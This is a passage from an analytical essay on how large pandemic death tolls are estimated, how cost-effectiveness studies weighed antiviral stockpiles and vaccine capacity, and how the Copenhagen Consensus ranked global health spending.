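The exceedance probability is the share of years in the catalogue in which an event of at least a given size begins. If an event that kills at least 10 million people begins in 4,200 of the 100,000 years, the annual exceedance probability is 4.2%. The results for respiratory pandemics (influenza and new coronaviruses) were as follows.

| Deaths worldwide, at least | Chance in one year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 25 years |
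|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
| 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
| 25 million | 2.6% | 23% | 48% |
| 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

Adding up the simulated deaths and dividing by 100,000 gives an expected annual loss of 2.5 million deaths. The area under the published points on the curve also comes to about 2.5 million. The distribution of deaths has a very heavy tail. The 1.4% of simulated events that kill more than 50 million people cause 68% of the deaths, while about half of the events average 120 deaths each and together cause 0.003%.

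Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, or one every 33 to 50 years on average. It is less clear which death toll they mean. On their own curve, a 2–3% chance corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths, which fits COVID-19 only if its toll was close to WHO's estimate of 22.1 million excess deaths. But they quote 6.5 million reported deaths alongside the probability, and the yearly chance of an event of that size is more than 4% on the curve.

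The importance of pandemics relative to other infectious diseases depends heavily on the estimate used. *The World Economic Forum and the Deus Ex Machina of Disease-X*, an article in International Health Policies by four critics of pandemic spending, puts annual deaths at about 1.3 million for tuberculosis and more than 600,000 for malaria. HIV kills roughly another 600,000. By the 2025 estimate, respiratory pandemics kill as many people in an average year as all three diseases together. By Fan, Jamison and Summers' figure, influenza pandemics kill only slightly more people than malaria, and by the 2017 figure they kill far fewer than any of the three.

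The 2025 total splits into 1.6 million deaths a year from influenza and 890,000 from coronaviruses. The same team's influenza estimate had risen sevenfold in eight years, during which no influenza pandemic occurred. The team attributes the increase to new data, scientific advances, corrections for underreporting and changes in population. The revision is a better guide to the estimate's uncertainty than the published intervals, which are mostly 5–20% of the estimated probabilities and reflect only random variation within the catalogue. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and they give no interval for the 2.5 million because it would look too precise.

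The three estimates are not independent. Fan, Jamison and Summers used some numbers from Madhav's earlier work with the AIR model, and Jamison co-wrote the 2025 chapter. Agreement between the three would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates, and their disagreement is more striking.

### What a short record can show

If the 2025 estimates are right, a pandemic that kills 10 million people has a 4.2% chance of occurring each year, and the chance of thirty years without one is 0.958^30, or 28%. For a pandemic that kills 100 million, the yearly chance is 0.6%, and the chance of thirty years without one is 0.994^30, or about 83%. An official who checked the estimates against the thirty years before COVID-19 would therefore most likely find no pandemic of that larger size, even if the estimates were exactly right.

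Thirty years without a 10-million-death pandemic is some evidence about the yearly chance of one. Such a gap has a probability of 74% if the yearly chance is 1% and 28% if it is 4.2%, so someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now favour 1% by a bit less than three to one. The same record is almost no help in estimating the yearly chance of a 100-million-death pandemic. Thirty years without one has a probability of 97% if the yearly chance is 0.1% and 83% if it is 0.6%. At 0.6%, it takes about 115 years to have an even chance of seeing one, and about 500 years to have a 95% chance.

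A longer record gives a better test of the middle of the curve. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills at least 10 people per 10,000 at about 4.5%. Fan and colleagues put it at 1.6% for influenza alone. The 1918 pandemic was the only one that severe among the influenza pandemics since 1700 whose death tolls Fan and colleagues could establish. COVID-19 was also that severe, and two such pandemics in more than 320 years is about 0.6% a year. The older records are poor and may miss severe pandemics, so the period since 1900 is a fairer test. If the yearly chance had been 4.5% from 1900 to 2023, the probability of seeing no more than two such pandemics would be about 8%.

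An 8% result does not refute the model, which describes the world today rather than the average of the last century. Madhav and colleagues argue that the risk has risen because people have more contact with wild animals, farm livestock more intensively and travel more. They add that a small sample of a heavy-tailed process usually misses the worst cases, so estimates of the tail tend to grow as new events occur. Before 2014, for example, no Ebola outbreak had been even a tenth as large as the West African epidemic. Still, their figure looks high against the historical record unless the risk has risen, so it depends heavily on the evidence for that rise.

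### How heavy the tail is

The simulations estimate the probability of extremely deadly pandemics from assumptions about how viruses spread. Other researchers have tried to estimate it from historical records. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics from 429 BC to COVID-19, each with more than 1,000 estimated deaths. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million.

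"Tail risk of contagious diseases", by Cirillo and Taleb, fits a power law, in which the chance that a death toll exceeds x shrinks in proportion to x^(−1/ξ). The parameter ξ measures how heavy the tail is, and the paper estimates it at 1.62. An epidemic ten times as deadly is then only about four times as rare, so each tenfold increase in size adds more to the average than the one before, and the average is infinite. On Fan, Jamison and Summers' curve, a pandemic ten times as deadly is about twenty times as rare, so each tenfold increase adds less and the average is finite.

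Cirillo and Taleb acknowledge that no epidemic can kill more people than are alive, so they rescaled the data to have no upper limit, fitted the power law, and converted the result back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the average came to 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. For all epidemics in the set, it was 7 million instead of 4.9 million. These averages are per epidemic, not per year, so they can't be compared directly with the 2.5 million. They do suggest that a simple average of past death tolls is too low.

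The estimate of ξ has a standard error of 0.52, so the true value could be below 1, in which case the average would be finite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, to the same 72 epidemics. It fitted well, and its average is always finite. When he ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on 72 artificial epidemics generated from this distribution, the results pointed to an infinite average, as they had for the real data. The power law described the data as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, those above 350,000 deaths.

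Corral is right that 72 events cannot settle the mathematical form of the distribution. His fitted values imply a finite average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, but more than half of that comes from death tolls larger than the present population of the world. The finite average is therefore not very reassuring for a budget, because it still depends on the part of the curve that nobody has observed, including tolls that are impossible.

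Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger data set that covers four centuries. They measured intensity as deaths divided by world population and by the epidemic's duration. They found that the rate of epidemics has varied widely, and that the probability of extreme epidemics falls only slowly as intensity rises. They reported that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 pandemic ranged from 0.27% to 1.75% at different times since 1600. They also extrapolated that a pandemic that kills most of humanity would occur on average once in under 12,000 years, but this figure cannot be checked against the data.

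Marani and colleagues' best-known result is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime, which they warned may double in coming decades. *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, an account from Duke-NUS, one of the universities involved, gives a yearly chance of 2% and applies the 38% to someone born in 2000 by the time of the study. Over a full lifetime of 73 years, 2% a year would give 77%, while a lifetime chance of 38% means only about 0.65% a year. The higher yearly figure supports Madhav and colleagues' 2–3%, while the lower one is about a quarter of their estimate.

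Planners can use the curve without relying on its average by choosing a yearly probability and preparing for a pandemic of the corresponding size. Engineers often design bridges for winds with a 2% chance each year, and may build high-risk levees for floods with a 0.1% chance. Cirillo and Taleb similarly recommend planning for extremes, as Dutch engineers do when they build dykes, and consider it a mistake to compare average deaths from epidemics with deaths from heart disease or car accidents. Madhav and colleagues suggest that every country could commit to handling a respiratory outbreak with a 5% chance each year, which on their curve is a pandemic with 5.6 million deaths worldwide. But pandemics with return periods of up to 35 years make up only 13% of the expected annual loss, so a country that met only the 5% standard would be unprepared for the pandemics that cause most of that loss.

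### The Leeds critique

REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, has challenged both the claim that pandemic risk is rising and the size of the estimates. Its members include Garrett Wallace Brown, a professor of global health policy, and David Bell, a doctor who formerly worked for WHO. In *Urgent pandemic messaging of WHO, World Bank, and G20*, Bell, Brown and colleagues (2024) reviewed the sources behind statements by these organizations, including the G20 group of large economies. They concluded that the organizations had grossly misrepresented the urgency and burden of outbreaks. They fear that the resulting plans will take money and attention from diseases that kill more people.

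REPPARE criticized the simulations directly in *When models and reality clash* (2024), which examined an earlier version that Madhav and colleagues had released through the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Its case against a rising trend is strong. Laboratories in the 1960s could not tell most small outbreaks from background illness, and tests that identify a virus by its genes came into use only after 1983, so some of the recorded rise must come from better detection. Madhav's team had cited a study, by several of the same modellers, that found an exponential rise in deaths from certain animal-borne viruses. REPPARE found that this rise depended on two Ebola outbreaks, in West Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Without Ebola, deaths in the series fell to near zero in the fifteen years before 2020.

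A later related paper, *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks*, examined the major outbreaks that a G20 panel had listed to argue that risk was growing. Excluding COVID-19 and the 2009 influenza pandemic, the listed outbreaks killed fewer than 26,000 people in two decades. The dispute continues in *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which examines the panel's newer report.

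Removing the largest events from a heavy-tailed record will always make the rest look minor, so the 26,000 figure is weak evidence about the risk of another COVID-19. The point about detection is harder to answer, because Madhav and colleagues concede that better diagnosis may have shaped the data. Their estimate of 2.5 million does not extrapolate any trend, so it would not automatically fall if the trend turned out to be an artifact of better detection. But that would remove the best explanation of why the estimate is higher than the historical record.

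REPPARE's main objection to the 2.5 million figure is that it comes from enormous pandemics that have never happened. This objection is weak for the largest, rarest pandemics. If the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million people is 0.6%, the probability of a century without one is 55%. The claim that nothing so large has happened also depends on counting deaths without adjusting for population. At the death rates of 1918, between 87 and 433 million people would die today. REPPARE also asks where the model's 19,000 yearly deaths from Ebola and similar viruses in Africa are occurring, which confuses an average with a typical year. A better test is the model's 8.1% yearly chance of an epidemic of this kind with at least 10,000 deaths. Only one has occurred since doctors first identified Ebola in 1976, and at 8.1% a year, the probability of one or none in that time is about 9%. So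 the model's estimate is somewhat high compared with the record here too, though not impossibly so.

The critics have a stronger argument about medicine. Most people who died in 1918 probably died of bacterial infections that followed the influenza, and antibiotics now treat many of these. Madhav and colleagues say their simulations include medical technology, though they do not show how much difference it makes, so REPPARE goes too far in claiming that the model takes no account of modern treatment. Antibiotics would also do little against a virus that kills directly, as the COVID-19 virus often did.

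In the simulations, people aged 20 to 39 account for 710,000 of the 2.5 million expected deaths. This pattern is closer to the 1918 influenza pandemic than to COVID-19, which mostly killed the old. Madhav and colleagues count deaths, not years of life lost, so the age pattern does not affect their headline estimate. It would matter a great deal to anyone converting the deaths into DALYs to compare pandemics with malaria, which mainly kills small children.

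REPPARE also objects to the use of COVID-19 as evidence, because Madhav and colleagues say they model only natural outbreaks and the virus may have escaped from a laboratory. If it did, the model's estimate of natural risk is too high. The total risk would not fall by the same amount, though, because it would also include laboratory accidents.

Most of the omissions the modellers list would raise their estimate. They leave out viruses spread by insects, drug-resistant bacteria, deliberate attacks, laboratory accidents and diseases unknown to science, as well as deaths after a pandemic virus becomes seasonal. They therefore call 2.5 million a lower bound. This holds only if their estimate for the part they did model is not too high, which is disputed. They also acknowledge that their results for the most extreme pandemics depend on guesses about behaviour, since governments might act more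 forcefully than the model assumes, or society might collapse.

Everyone who wrote the 2025 chapter except Jamison works or has worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that absorbed Madhav's former employer, Metabiota. Ginkgo's biosecurity business ran the simulations, and the Norwegian aid agency and a research centre at the University of Bergen provided funding. Ginkgo gains if governments believe the risk is high, so outside checks matter. These are difficult because the modellers have released some of their data but treat the model code as a trade secret. Outsiders therefore cannot rerun the simulations with different assumptions about antibiotics or the age of the victims to see how far the 2.5 million estimate would fall. The 2025 chapter came out after the Leeds critique but does not cite it, and the modellers do not appear to have replied elsewhere.

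## Cost-effectiveness analysis when the disease may never come

Even with an exact estimate of the expected loss from pandemics, a health ministry deciding what to buy would need to know how much health each purchase would add, and at what price. Health economists express this as a cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost of a measure divided by the extra health it brings. If a new treatment costs €3 million more than the old one and gives patients 200 more years of life, its ratio is €15,000 per life-year gained. Many analysts count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) instead, so that a year in poor health counts for less than a year in good health.

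The ministry then compares the ratio with a threshold, the most it will pay for a unit of health. In principle, the threshold reflects opportunity cost. If the health service can gain a life-year elsewhere for €20,000, funding a measure that costs €50,000 per life-year loses more health elsewhere than the measure provides.

### Multiplying the benefit by a probability

A ministry that buys a pandemic stockpile pays now but gains health benefits only if a pandemic comes, whereas a hospital that buys a cancer drug knows it will have patients to treat. Suppose the stockpile costs €100 million and would save 50,000 life-years in a pandemic. If a pandemic were certain, the stockpile would cost €2,000 per life-year saved. If the chance were 5%, the expected gain would be 2,500 life-years, at €40,000 each.

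A fuller version also counts the money that the stockpile would save during a pandemic, such as hospital bills that nobody has to pay. Let

- C = the cost of buying and storing the stockpile, which the ministry pays in any case
- p = the chance of a pandemic during the period
- L = the life-years the stockpile would save in a pandemic
- S = the money it would save in a pandemic, after the cost of handing it out
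- λ = the threshold

The expected ratio is (C − pS) / (pL). The stockpile is worth buying if this is no higher than λ. The break-even probability p* follows in three steps:

- (C − p\*S) / (p\*L) = λ
- C = p\*(λL + S)
- p\* = C / (λL + S)

A minister who distrusts every forecast can still use the last line, because it requires judging only whether p is above or below p\*, not knowing the true value of p.

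### The Dutch stockpile

The clearest worked example is a Dutch study of the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu). In *Investment decisions in influenza pandemic contingency planning*, Lugnér and Postma (2009) asked whether a stock for five million people would be worth its cost. The Netherlands already had such a stock, so the practical question was whether to renew it.

They chose a 30-year period because three influenza pandemics had occurred in the twentieth century. They compared a stock of bulk powder, which lasts ten years, with the mixture the Netherlands had bought, which was two-thirds powder and one-third ready-made capsules that last five years. The cost covered replacing expired drugs, cooling, inspection and security, plus 4% for the opportunity cost of the money. The country had no official cost-effectiveness threshold, so they used the commonly suggested €20,000 per life-year.

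They estimated the benefit by simulating an epidemic in a population of 16.6 million with and without the drugs. Each patient infected 1.73 others at the start, a figure from the 1957 pandemic, and 38% of the population fell ill if nobody intervened. Infection was about as deadly as seasonal influenza. In the simulation, 80% of people with symptoms took the drug, and treatment halved deaths, the health care needed for complications and the time patients were infectious.

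The powder was cost-effective if the chance of a pandemic in 30 years was above 23%, and the mixture if it was above 29%. If the chance is the same every year, these cut-offs correspond to one pandemic every 115 years and every 88 years. Lugnér and Postma judged the stockpile cost-effective because the "observed" risk was 37%, above both cut-offs. At that risk, the mixture cost about €15,000 per life-year.

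The 37% is lower than their own assumptions imply. With a 3% chance each year, the average number of pandemics in 30 years is 0.9. The standard formula for rare independent events then gives a 37% chance of exactly one pandemic, 16% of two and 5% of three, and a 59% chance of at least one. A stockpile is useful in the first pandemic whether or not another follows, so 59% is the better figure for their formula.

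The published results also make it possible to estimate the quantities behind them. If there was no pandemic, the mixture would cost about €177 million. Together with the 29% cut-off and the €15,000 ratio, this implies that the drugs would save roughly 26,000 life-years and €80 million in a pandemic, after discounting:

- Cut-off: 177 million / (20,000 × 26,000 + 80 million) = 29.5%
- Ratio at 37%: (177 million − 0.37 × 80 million) / (0.37 × 26,000) = about €15,300
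- Ratio at 59%: (177 million − 0.59 × 80 million) / (0.59 × 26,000) = about €8,500

At the threshold, €177 million would buy nearly 8,900 life-years elsewhere in the Dutch health service. Buying the stockpile means giving up those years for certain in exchange for a chance of saving 26,000. The ratio of €15,000 describes neither outcome, since the country would pay under €6,000 per life-year if a pandemic came and get nothing for its money if none did.

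Stockpiling failed the test in two of the variations that Lugnér and Postma tried. In one, 50% of the population fell ill. This is surprising because a larger pandemic leaves more lives to save, but they assumed that the government would buy enough for every patient, so the cost rose too, and treatment probably does less to slow a virus that spreads so easily. In the other, the campaign reached only 60% of people with symptoms. In both cases, the cut-off was 37% or more.

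Counting the working days that treatment would save reversed both conclusions. It also cut the break-even risk for the mixture from 29% to 11%, which implies that the savings in a pandemic rose from about €80 million to €1.1 billion. Most of the stockpile's value therefore came from the working days saved, a benefit outside the health service that would pay for it.

### The same sum in other countries

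Ten years earlier, Meltzer, Cox and Fukuda (1999), in *The economic impact of pandemic influenza in the United States*, had estimated how much the country should pay each year to be ready to vaccinate people during a pandemic. They called this amount an insurance premium and calculated it by multiplying the net return from vaccination by the yearly chance of a pandemic.

If a quarter of Americans fall ill, the vaccine works well, 60% of people take it and vaccination costs $21 per person, the premium is $1,528 million a year for pandemics every 30 years, $762 million for every 60 and $459 million for every 100. Across all the assumptions tested, it ranged from $48 million to $2,184 million. The premium is the most it would make sense to spend each year. It is a generous limit because it counts the whole benefit of mass vaccination as a result of the yearly payments, when some vaccination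 would presumably take place without them.

Their results also depended on valuing each death by lost future earnings, which put the death of a working-age adult at over $1 million and that of a person over 65 at about $74,000. Older people with existing illnesses ranked first for vaccination if the aim was to protect those most likely to die, but fifth out of six groups if the aim was economic return. Cost-effectiveness ratios avoid this particular problem because they are based on life-years without a price attached, though they still favour the young.

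For Israel, Balicer, Huerta and colleagues (2005), in *Cost-Benefit of Stockpiling Drugs for Influenza Pandemic*, assumed a 3% yearly chance of a pandemic. Stockpiling oseltamivir to treat every patient returned $2.44 for each dollar spent, and treating only high-risk patients returned $3.68. These returns are proportional to the probability of a pandemic, so at one pandemic per century, treating only high-risk patients would return $1.23 and treating everyone would lose money. Balicer and colleagues left out the value of lives saved, which they thought would have raised the returns about sixfold. Most of the return again came from working days saved. When only health care costs were counted, treating everyone returned 30 cents for each dollar spent. For Singapore, Lee, Phua and colleagues (2006), in *Economics of Neuraminidase Inhibitor Stockpiling for Pandemic Influenza, Singapore*, also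 favoured stockpiling.

Siddiqui and Edmunds (2008), in *Cost-effectiveness of Antiviral Stockpiling and Near-Patient Testing for Potential Influenza Pandemic*, studied the British government's order of 14.6 million antiviral courses, enough for almost a quarter of the population. They estimated that the stockpile would cost about £1,900 per QALY if the next pandemic was as deadly as that of 1918, and about £13,700 if it resembled those of 1957 and 1968. Both figures were below their threshold of £30,000 per QALY.

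These two results should not be averaged directly, because the cost is the same but the health gain differs sevenfold. If one pandemic in three were like 1918, as in the twentieth century, the average gain would be about 285,000 QALYs for £1,248 million, or £4,400 per QALY. Nearly 80% of that gain would come from the severe pandemic. The Dutch calculation left out this gain because it assumed a virus no deadlier than seasonal influenza.

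| Study | Measure | Chance of a pandemic | How it counted deaths | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltzer and colleagues | Vaccination, United States | 1 in 30 to 1 in 100 a year | Lost earnings | Worth $48 million to $2,184 million a year |
| Balicer and colleagues | Antivirals, Israel | 3% a year | Left out | $2.44 to $3.68 back per dollar |
| Siddiqui and Edmunds | Antivirals, Britain | Certain, in 30 years | QALYs | £1,900 or £13,700 per QALY |
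| Lugnér and Postma | Antivirals, Netherlands | 37% in 30 years | Life-years | €15,000 per life-year |

Unusually, the probability was the least doubtful input. The stockpiles broke even at around one pandemic every 80 to 120 years, and four influenza pandemics occurred between 1918 and 2009. An official could accept an annual probability of 3% without believing in a heavy tail or any commercial model.

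### An uncertain date is not a late date

British analysts discounted future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year. Siddiqui and Edmunds handled the random timing of the next pandemic by assuming it would come in exactly 30 years. At 3.5%, a benefit that far off is worth 1/1.035^30, or 36%, of its undiscounted value.

But a virus that appears every 30 years on average may appear next winter. If the yearly chance of a pandemic is p and the discount rate is r, the chance that the next one comes in year t is p(1 − p)^(t−1), and a benefit in that year is multiplied by 1/(1 + r)^t. Summed over all years, the expected present value of one unit of benefit is p/(p + r). With p at 1 in 30 and r at 3.5%, this is 0.49, compared with 0.36 if the pandemic is assumed to come in year 30. Fixing the date therefore removed about a quarter of the stockpile's health benefit, and at a discount rate of 6% it would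 remove about half.

The error made little difference in this case, because the stockpile's cost per QALY, £3,800 or £28,000, remained below the threshold even if the pandemic came in 45 years. It could change the conclusion for a measure closer to the threshold. It also favours ordinary health care in any comparison, since the benefits of that care begin at once and need no assumption about dates.

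### Do the drugs save lives?

The drugs' effect on deaths was much less certain than the probability of a pandemic. Siddiqui and Edmunds had no data on it, so they assumed that oseltamivir was as effective at preventing deaths as at preventing hospital admissions. Their results depended heavily on this assumption, since deaths made up 94% of the health lost in the 1918 scenario. They took the effect on admissions from a 2003 pooled analysis by Kaiser and colleagues, which Lugnér and Postma also cited. *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors*, a review of earlier reviews of the drug class that includes oseltamivir, lists Kaiser's analysis among those that drug companies carried out. According to the review, the underlying trials were too small to measure effects on hospital admissions or deaths, and most of the patients were healthy adults.

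The flaws in Kaiser's analysis led a team from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, to stop relying on published articles. For *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) asked the manufacturers for their full trial reports, including unpublished ones. The Cochrane reviews cast doubt on the claim that the drugs prevent serious complications. Reviewers funded by Roche, which makes oseltamivir, also examined the trials. Both groups found that the drug shortened ordinary influenza by some hours, according to *Clinicians' attitude towards a placebo-controlled randomised clinical trial*, but Cochrane's reviewers doubted that it did so by acting on the virus. Penttinen and Catchpole (2016) described "a heated public debate" over the drugs in *ECDC expert opinion on efficacy and effectiveness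 of neuraminidase inhibitors*, written for the European Union's disease control agency.

Supporters of stockpiling pointed to hospital records from the 2009 pandemic, in which patients who took the drugs died less often. Such comparisons can mislead because patients who die on the first day have had little time to receive a drug, so they tend to be counted as untreated. Wolkewitz and Schumacher (2016), in *Neuraminidase Inhibitors and Hospital Mortality in British Patients with H1N1 Influenza A*, corrected for this in the records of 1,391 British patients. Treated patients went home about three days sooner, but their death rate was practically the same as that of untreated patients (a ratio of 1.03, with a plausible range of 0.64 to 1.66). That range includes a fairly large benefit.

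Weak evidence need not rule out a stockpile. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions* describes a British model that took the effect on deaths from observational data and reduced it to allow for bias. At £20,000 per QALY, the model gave a net benefit (the money value of the expected health gain minus the cost) of £444 million.

Randomised evidence came only recently. Sandercock (2026), who chairs the committee monitoring the British RECOVERY trial, noted in March that the latest systematic review had data on deaths for just 74 patients. REMAP-CAP, an international trial in intensive care units, then reported results for 442 patients with influenza, randomly assigned to five days of oseltamivir, ten days of oseltamivir or no antiviral (UMC Utrecht, *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza*). About 20% of the patients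 given oseltamivir died within 90 days, compared with 14% of those given no antiviral (Burrell, Webb and Cheng, *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*).

Burrell and colleagues, who helped run the trial, stress that it covers only critically ill patients and leaves the evidence on milder influenza unchanged. The RECOVERY trial's organisers wrote in *Information for site staff in the UK* (2026) that a major unrecognised harm "would be very surprising", and continued to enrol critically ill patients. A Canadian comparison, *Oseltamivir Treatment vs Supportive Care for Seasonal Influenza Requiring Hospitalization*, also contrasts with the trial Burrell helped run. Among 11,073 hospital patients, the death rate was 1.8 percentage points lower with the drug, though doctors had chosen whom to treat.

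The stockpile plans relied on treating people within two days of their first symptoms, but no trial has been large enough to show whether that prevents deaths. In the Dutch analysis, if the drugs saved half as many life-years as Lugnér and Postma assumed, the cut-off for the mixture would rise from 29% to about 52%, still just below the 59% chance of a pandemic. If they saved a quarter as many, the cut-off would be about 84%, and the stockpile would not be cost-effective. With working days included, the cut-off would be 16% even if the drugs prevented no deaths, provided that they shortened illness and slowed the spread as much as the model assumed. The trials give little support for those assumptions either.

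Another doubt is whether antivirals would keep hospitals from being overwhelmed in a severe pandemic. Gavish and Huppert (2026), in *Transforming pandemic influenza antiviral stockpiling using a capacity-based approach*, modelled the hospital beds that Britain, Japan and the United States would need if every patient with symptoms received antivirals and the drugs cut admissions by 30–60%. Hospitals could meet demand in pandemics like those of 1957 and 1968, but in the most severe scenarios daily demand was still five to nine times their capacity. This does not overturn the favourable cost-effectiveness ratios, because a stockpile can save many lives even if hospitals are overwhelmed. But those ratios are best for a repeat of 1918, when getting the drugs to patients in time would also be hardest. Even with considerable delays, though, the British estimates would stay below the threshold of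 £30,000 per QALY. Siddiqui and Edmunds assumed that 70% of patients would receive the drugs within 48 hours. If only 35% did, the cost per QALY would double, to about £3,700 for a pandemic like that of 1918 and £27,000 for one like those of 1957 and 1968.

### Losses outside the clinic and across the border

Most of the criticism so far suggests that the ratios made stockpiling look too cost-effective. But economists also had reasons to think that the standard method undervalued pandemic measures. Beutels, Edmunds and Smith (2008), in *Partially wrong?*, called the method unfit for the purpose in the same month that Edmunds's British stockpile study appeared. They pointed out that health economists assume that everything outside the treatment under study stays the same. This is reasonable for a new blood-pressure pill, but a pandemic changes many other things at the same time.

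The usual method estimates health service costs by multiplying the number of cases by the average cost of a case in normal times. This leaves out the harm to patients with other illnesses, whose care is delayed when a pandemic fills the wards. Beutels and colleagues proposed valuing each delay by the QALYs lost. Healthy people also travel and spend less during an outbreak, and in the 2003 SARS outbreak this did more economic damage than the illness. Canada lost over $1 billion from fewer than 500 cases, according to Balicer and colleagues.

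Counting losses from fear and closures raises the value of some measures more than others. Early containment of an outbreak prevents both, so it should get credit for avoiding those losses. A drug that makes patients slightly less ill leaves most of the fear in place. Lugnér and Postma considered the omission of such losses and judged that postponed operations would barely change their cost-effectiveness ratio, which is plausible for antivirals. The omission matters much more for surveillance or a fast vaccine.

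National analyses also leave out the benefits to other countries. This hardly affects the results for a stockpile that the Dutch government buys for Dutch patients, but it can be decisive for a laboratory that identifies new viruses, because most of the people it protects live elsewhere. If a country with 1% of the world's population counted only its own 1% of the benefit, its break-even probability would be a hundred times too high. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues make this argument about sequencing the genes of viruses in poor countries in *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, the opening chapter of the 2025 *Disease Control Priorities* volume on pandemics. Sequencing may look like poor value to the country that pays for it, but its cost is tiny compared with the losses the world would avoid, so they want outside donors to share the cost.

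### How few studies there were

Antiviral stockpiles received more attention from economists than most kinds of preparedness. In *Cost-effectiveness of emergency preparedness measures in response to infectious respiratory disease outbreaks*, Vardavas, Nikitara and colleagues (2021) searched for economic studies of respiratory outbreaks published between 2003 and August 2019. They screened 20,513 records and kept 17 studies. Six of these estimated the cost of an outbreak, mostly from hospital or insurance data on influenza, and did not compare ways of reducing that cost.

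From the rest, Vardavas and colleagues concluded that masks and screening patients before admission were effective and saved money. They found that school closures worked but did not save money in the long run, and that giving antivirals to people at risk of infection was the best of the drug measures. The review covered only rich countries, and left out Japan and South Korea because it was for the European Union's disease control agency. It therefore offered no guidance to health ministries in poor countries, where the opportunity cost of preparedness is highest.

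The gap in evidence did not close quickly after COVID-19 began. Sharma and colleagues write that economic evaluations "remain limited". Their chapter ranks preparedness measures by expert opinion, gives costs as one, two or three dollar signs, and describes the ranking as tentative. High-priority items include laboratory safety rules, contact tracing and plans for extra clinical staff and beds. Without estimates of health gained per dollar, nobody can compare these measures on the same scale with measles vaccines or bed nets. A ministry that funds only measures with a known cost-effectiveness ratio will pass over them even if they are good value.

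### The value of being ready to make vaccines

Vaccine production is the main exception, because economists have now estimated the value of building factories before a pandemic. Sharma and colleagues report a calculation from the same volume in which the world spends about $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year to keep the capacity ready. Over ten years, this costs at most $110 billion and the benefits exceed the costs by $500 billion, so the benefits are roughly five to six times the costs. If the benefits are proportional to the chance of a pandemic, the investment would still break even at about a fifth of the assumed probability.

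That is a wider margin than the Dutch stockpile had. Factories can also make a vaccine for whichever virus appears, while a stock of oseltamivir is useful only against influenza that responds to it. The gain comes from having a vaccine sooner. Another estimate in the volume compares a vaccine ready in 100 days with one that takes a year. In a pandemic that would otherwise kill 38 million people, the faster vaccine prevents 99% of the deaths and saves $53.7 trillion in lives and economic losses.

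These trillions are the savings if such a pandemic occurs, so they should be multiplied by its probability before being compared with a budget. At a 1% yearly chance, $53.7 trillion becomes $537 billion a year. The 99% also depends on scientists designing a vaccine within 100 days, factories producing enough of it and people taking it. There is still no HIV vaccine after four decades of research. In 2021, supply was the main obstacle to vaccinating the world against COVID-19, which supports the case for more factories. But Sharma and colleagues note that misinformation and weak health systems also kept coverage low.

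A factory also needs something to make between pandemics to keep its staff and equipment ready. Sharma and colleagues suggest that smaller countries share regional plants, which could make influenza and COVID-19 vaccines for adults in normal years. But demand for influenza vaccine is low in many poor countries, partly because its cost-effectiveness there is uncertain. If demand stayed low, governments or donors would have to pay for idle capacity every year, much as the Dutch would have paid to replace unused drugs.

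## How ranking exercises chose their options

In 2004 Bjørn Lomborg, a Danish political scientist, asked a group of leading economists to rank measures against hunger, war, disease and climate change in a single list. He repeated the exercise, called the Copenhagen Consensus, in 2008 and 2012. The economists could rank only the proposals that other people had written up for them, so the results depended a good deal on how those proposals were selected.

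### From a long list to a panel

According to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Background*, the question in 2004 was where the world should start if it had $50 billion to spend on improving global welfare. The organisers approached this question in four steps.

1. They took a long list of problems that United Nations bodies were working on and cut it to ten "challenges", such as civil war, education and communicable disease. Economists and focus groups advised them.
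2. Specialists wrote a paper on each challenge, with estimates of the benefits and costs of a few ways to tackle it.
3. Other specialists wrote critical papers in reply.
4. Eight economists met in Copenhagen in May 2004, heard the specialists, and ranked the proposals.

Lomborg (2013), in *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place*, explains that members of the ranking panel had also helped cut the long list. To make the 2012 papers comparable, he asked for the same values in each, with a DALY worth either $1,000 or $5,000. The main result for each proposal was a benefit-cost ratio, the money value of its benefits divided by its cost.

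In 2004 the Copenhagen Consensus panel ranked new measures against HIV/AIDS first. Vitamin and mineral supplements came second, with a recommended $12 billion, followed by free trade and malaria control, according to the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus Final Results*. In 2008 supplements for children ranked first, freer trade second, and deworming schoolchildren sixth out of 30.

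The 2012 Copenhagen Consensus ranked ways to spend a notional $75 billion over four years, enough to raise existing aid by about 15%. More than 50 economists prepared papers on nearly 40 proposals, and a panel of five, including four Nobel laureates, found 16 worth funding. The top five were a package against undernutrition in small children, a subsidy for malaria drugs, childhood immunization, deworming and tuberculosis treatment. Early warning of natural disasters came seventh, research into cooling the planet artificially came twelfth, and research on an HIV vaccine came fourteenth. None of the 16 was a measure against pandemics.

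The panel used its own judgement as well as the ratios to rank the options. The malaria subsidy, with a ratio of 35:1, came second, but a proposal for flood walls with an average ratio of 60:1 did not make the list. Lomborg reports some influence on budgets, including millions more from the Danish government for HIV/AIDS projects after the 2004 ranking.

### How the disease papers picked their measures

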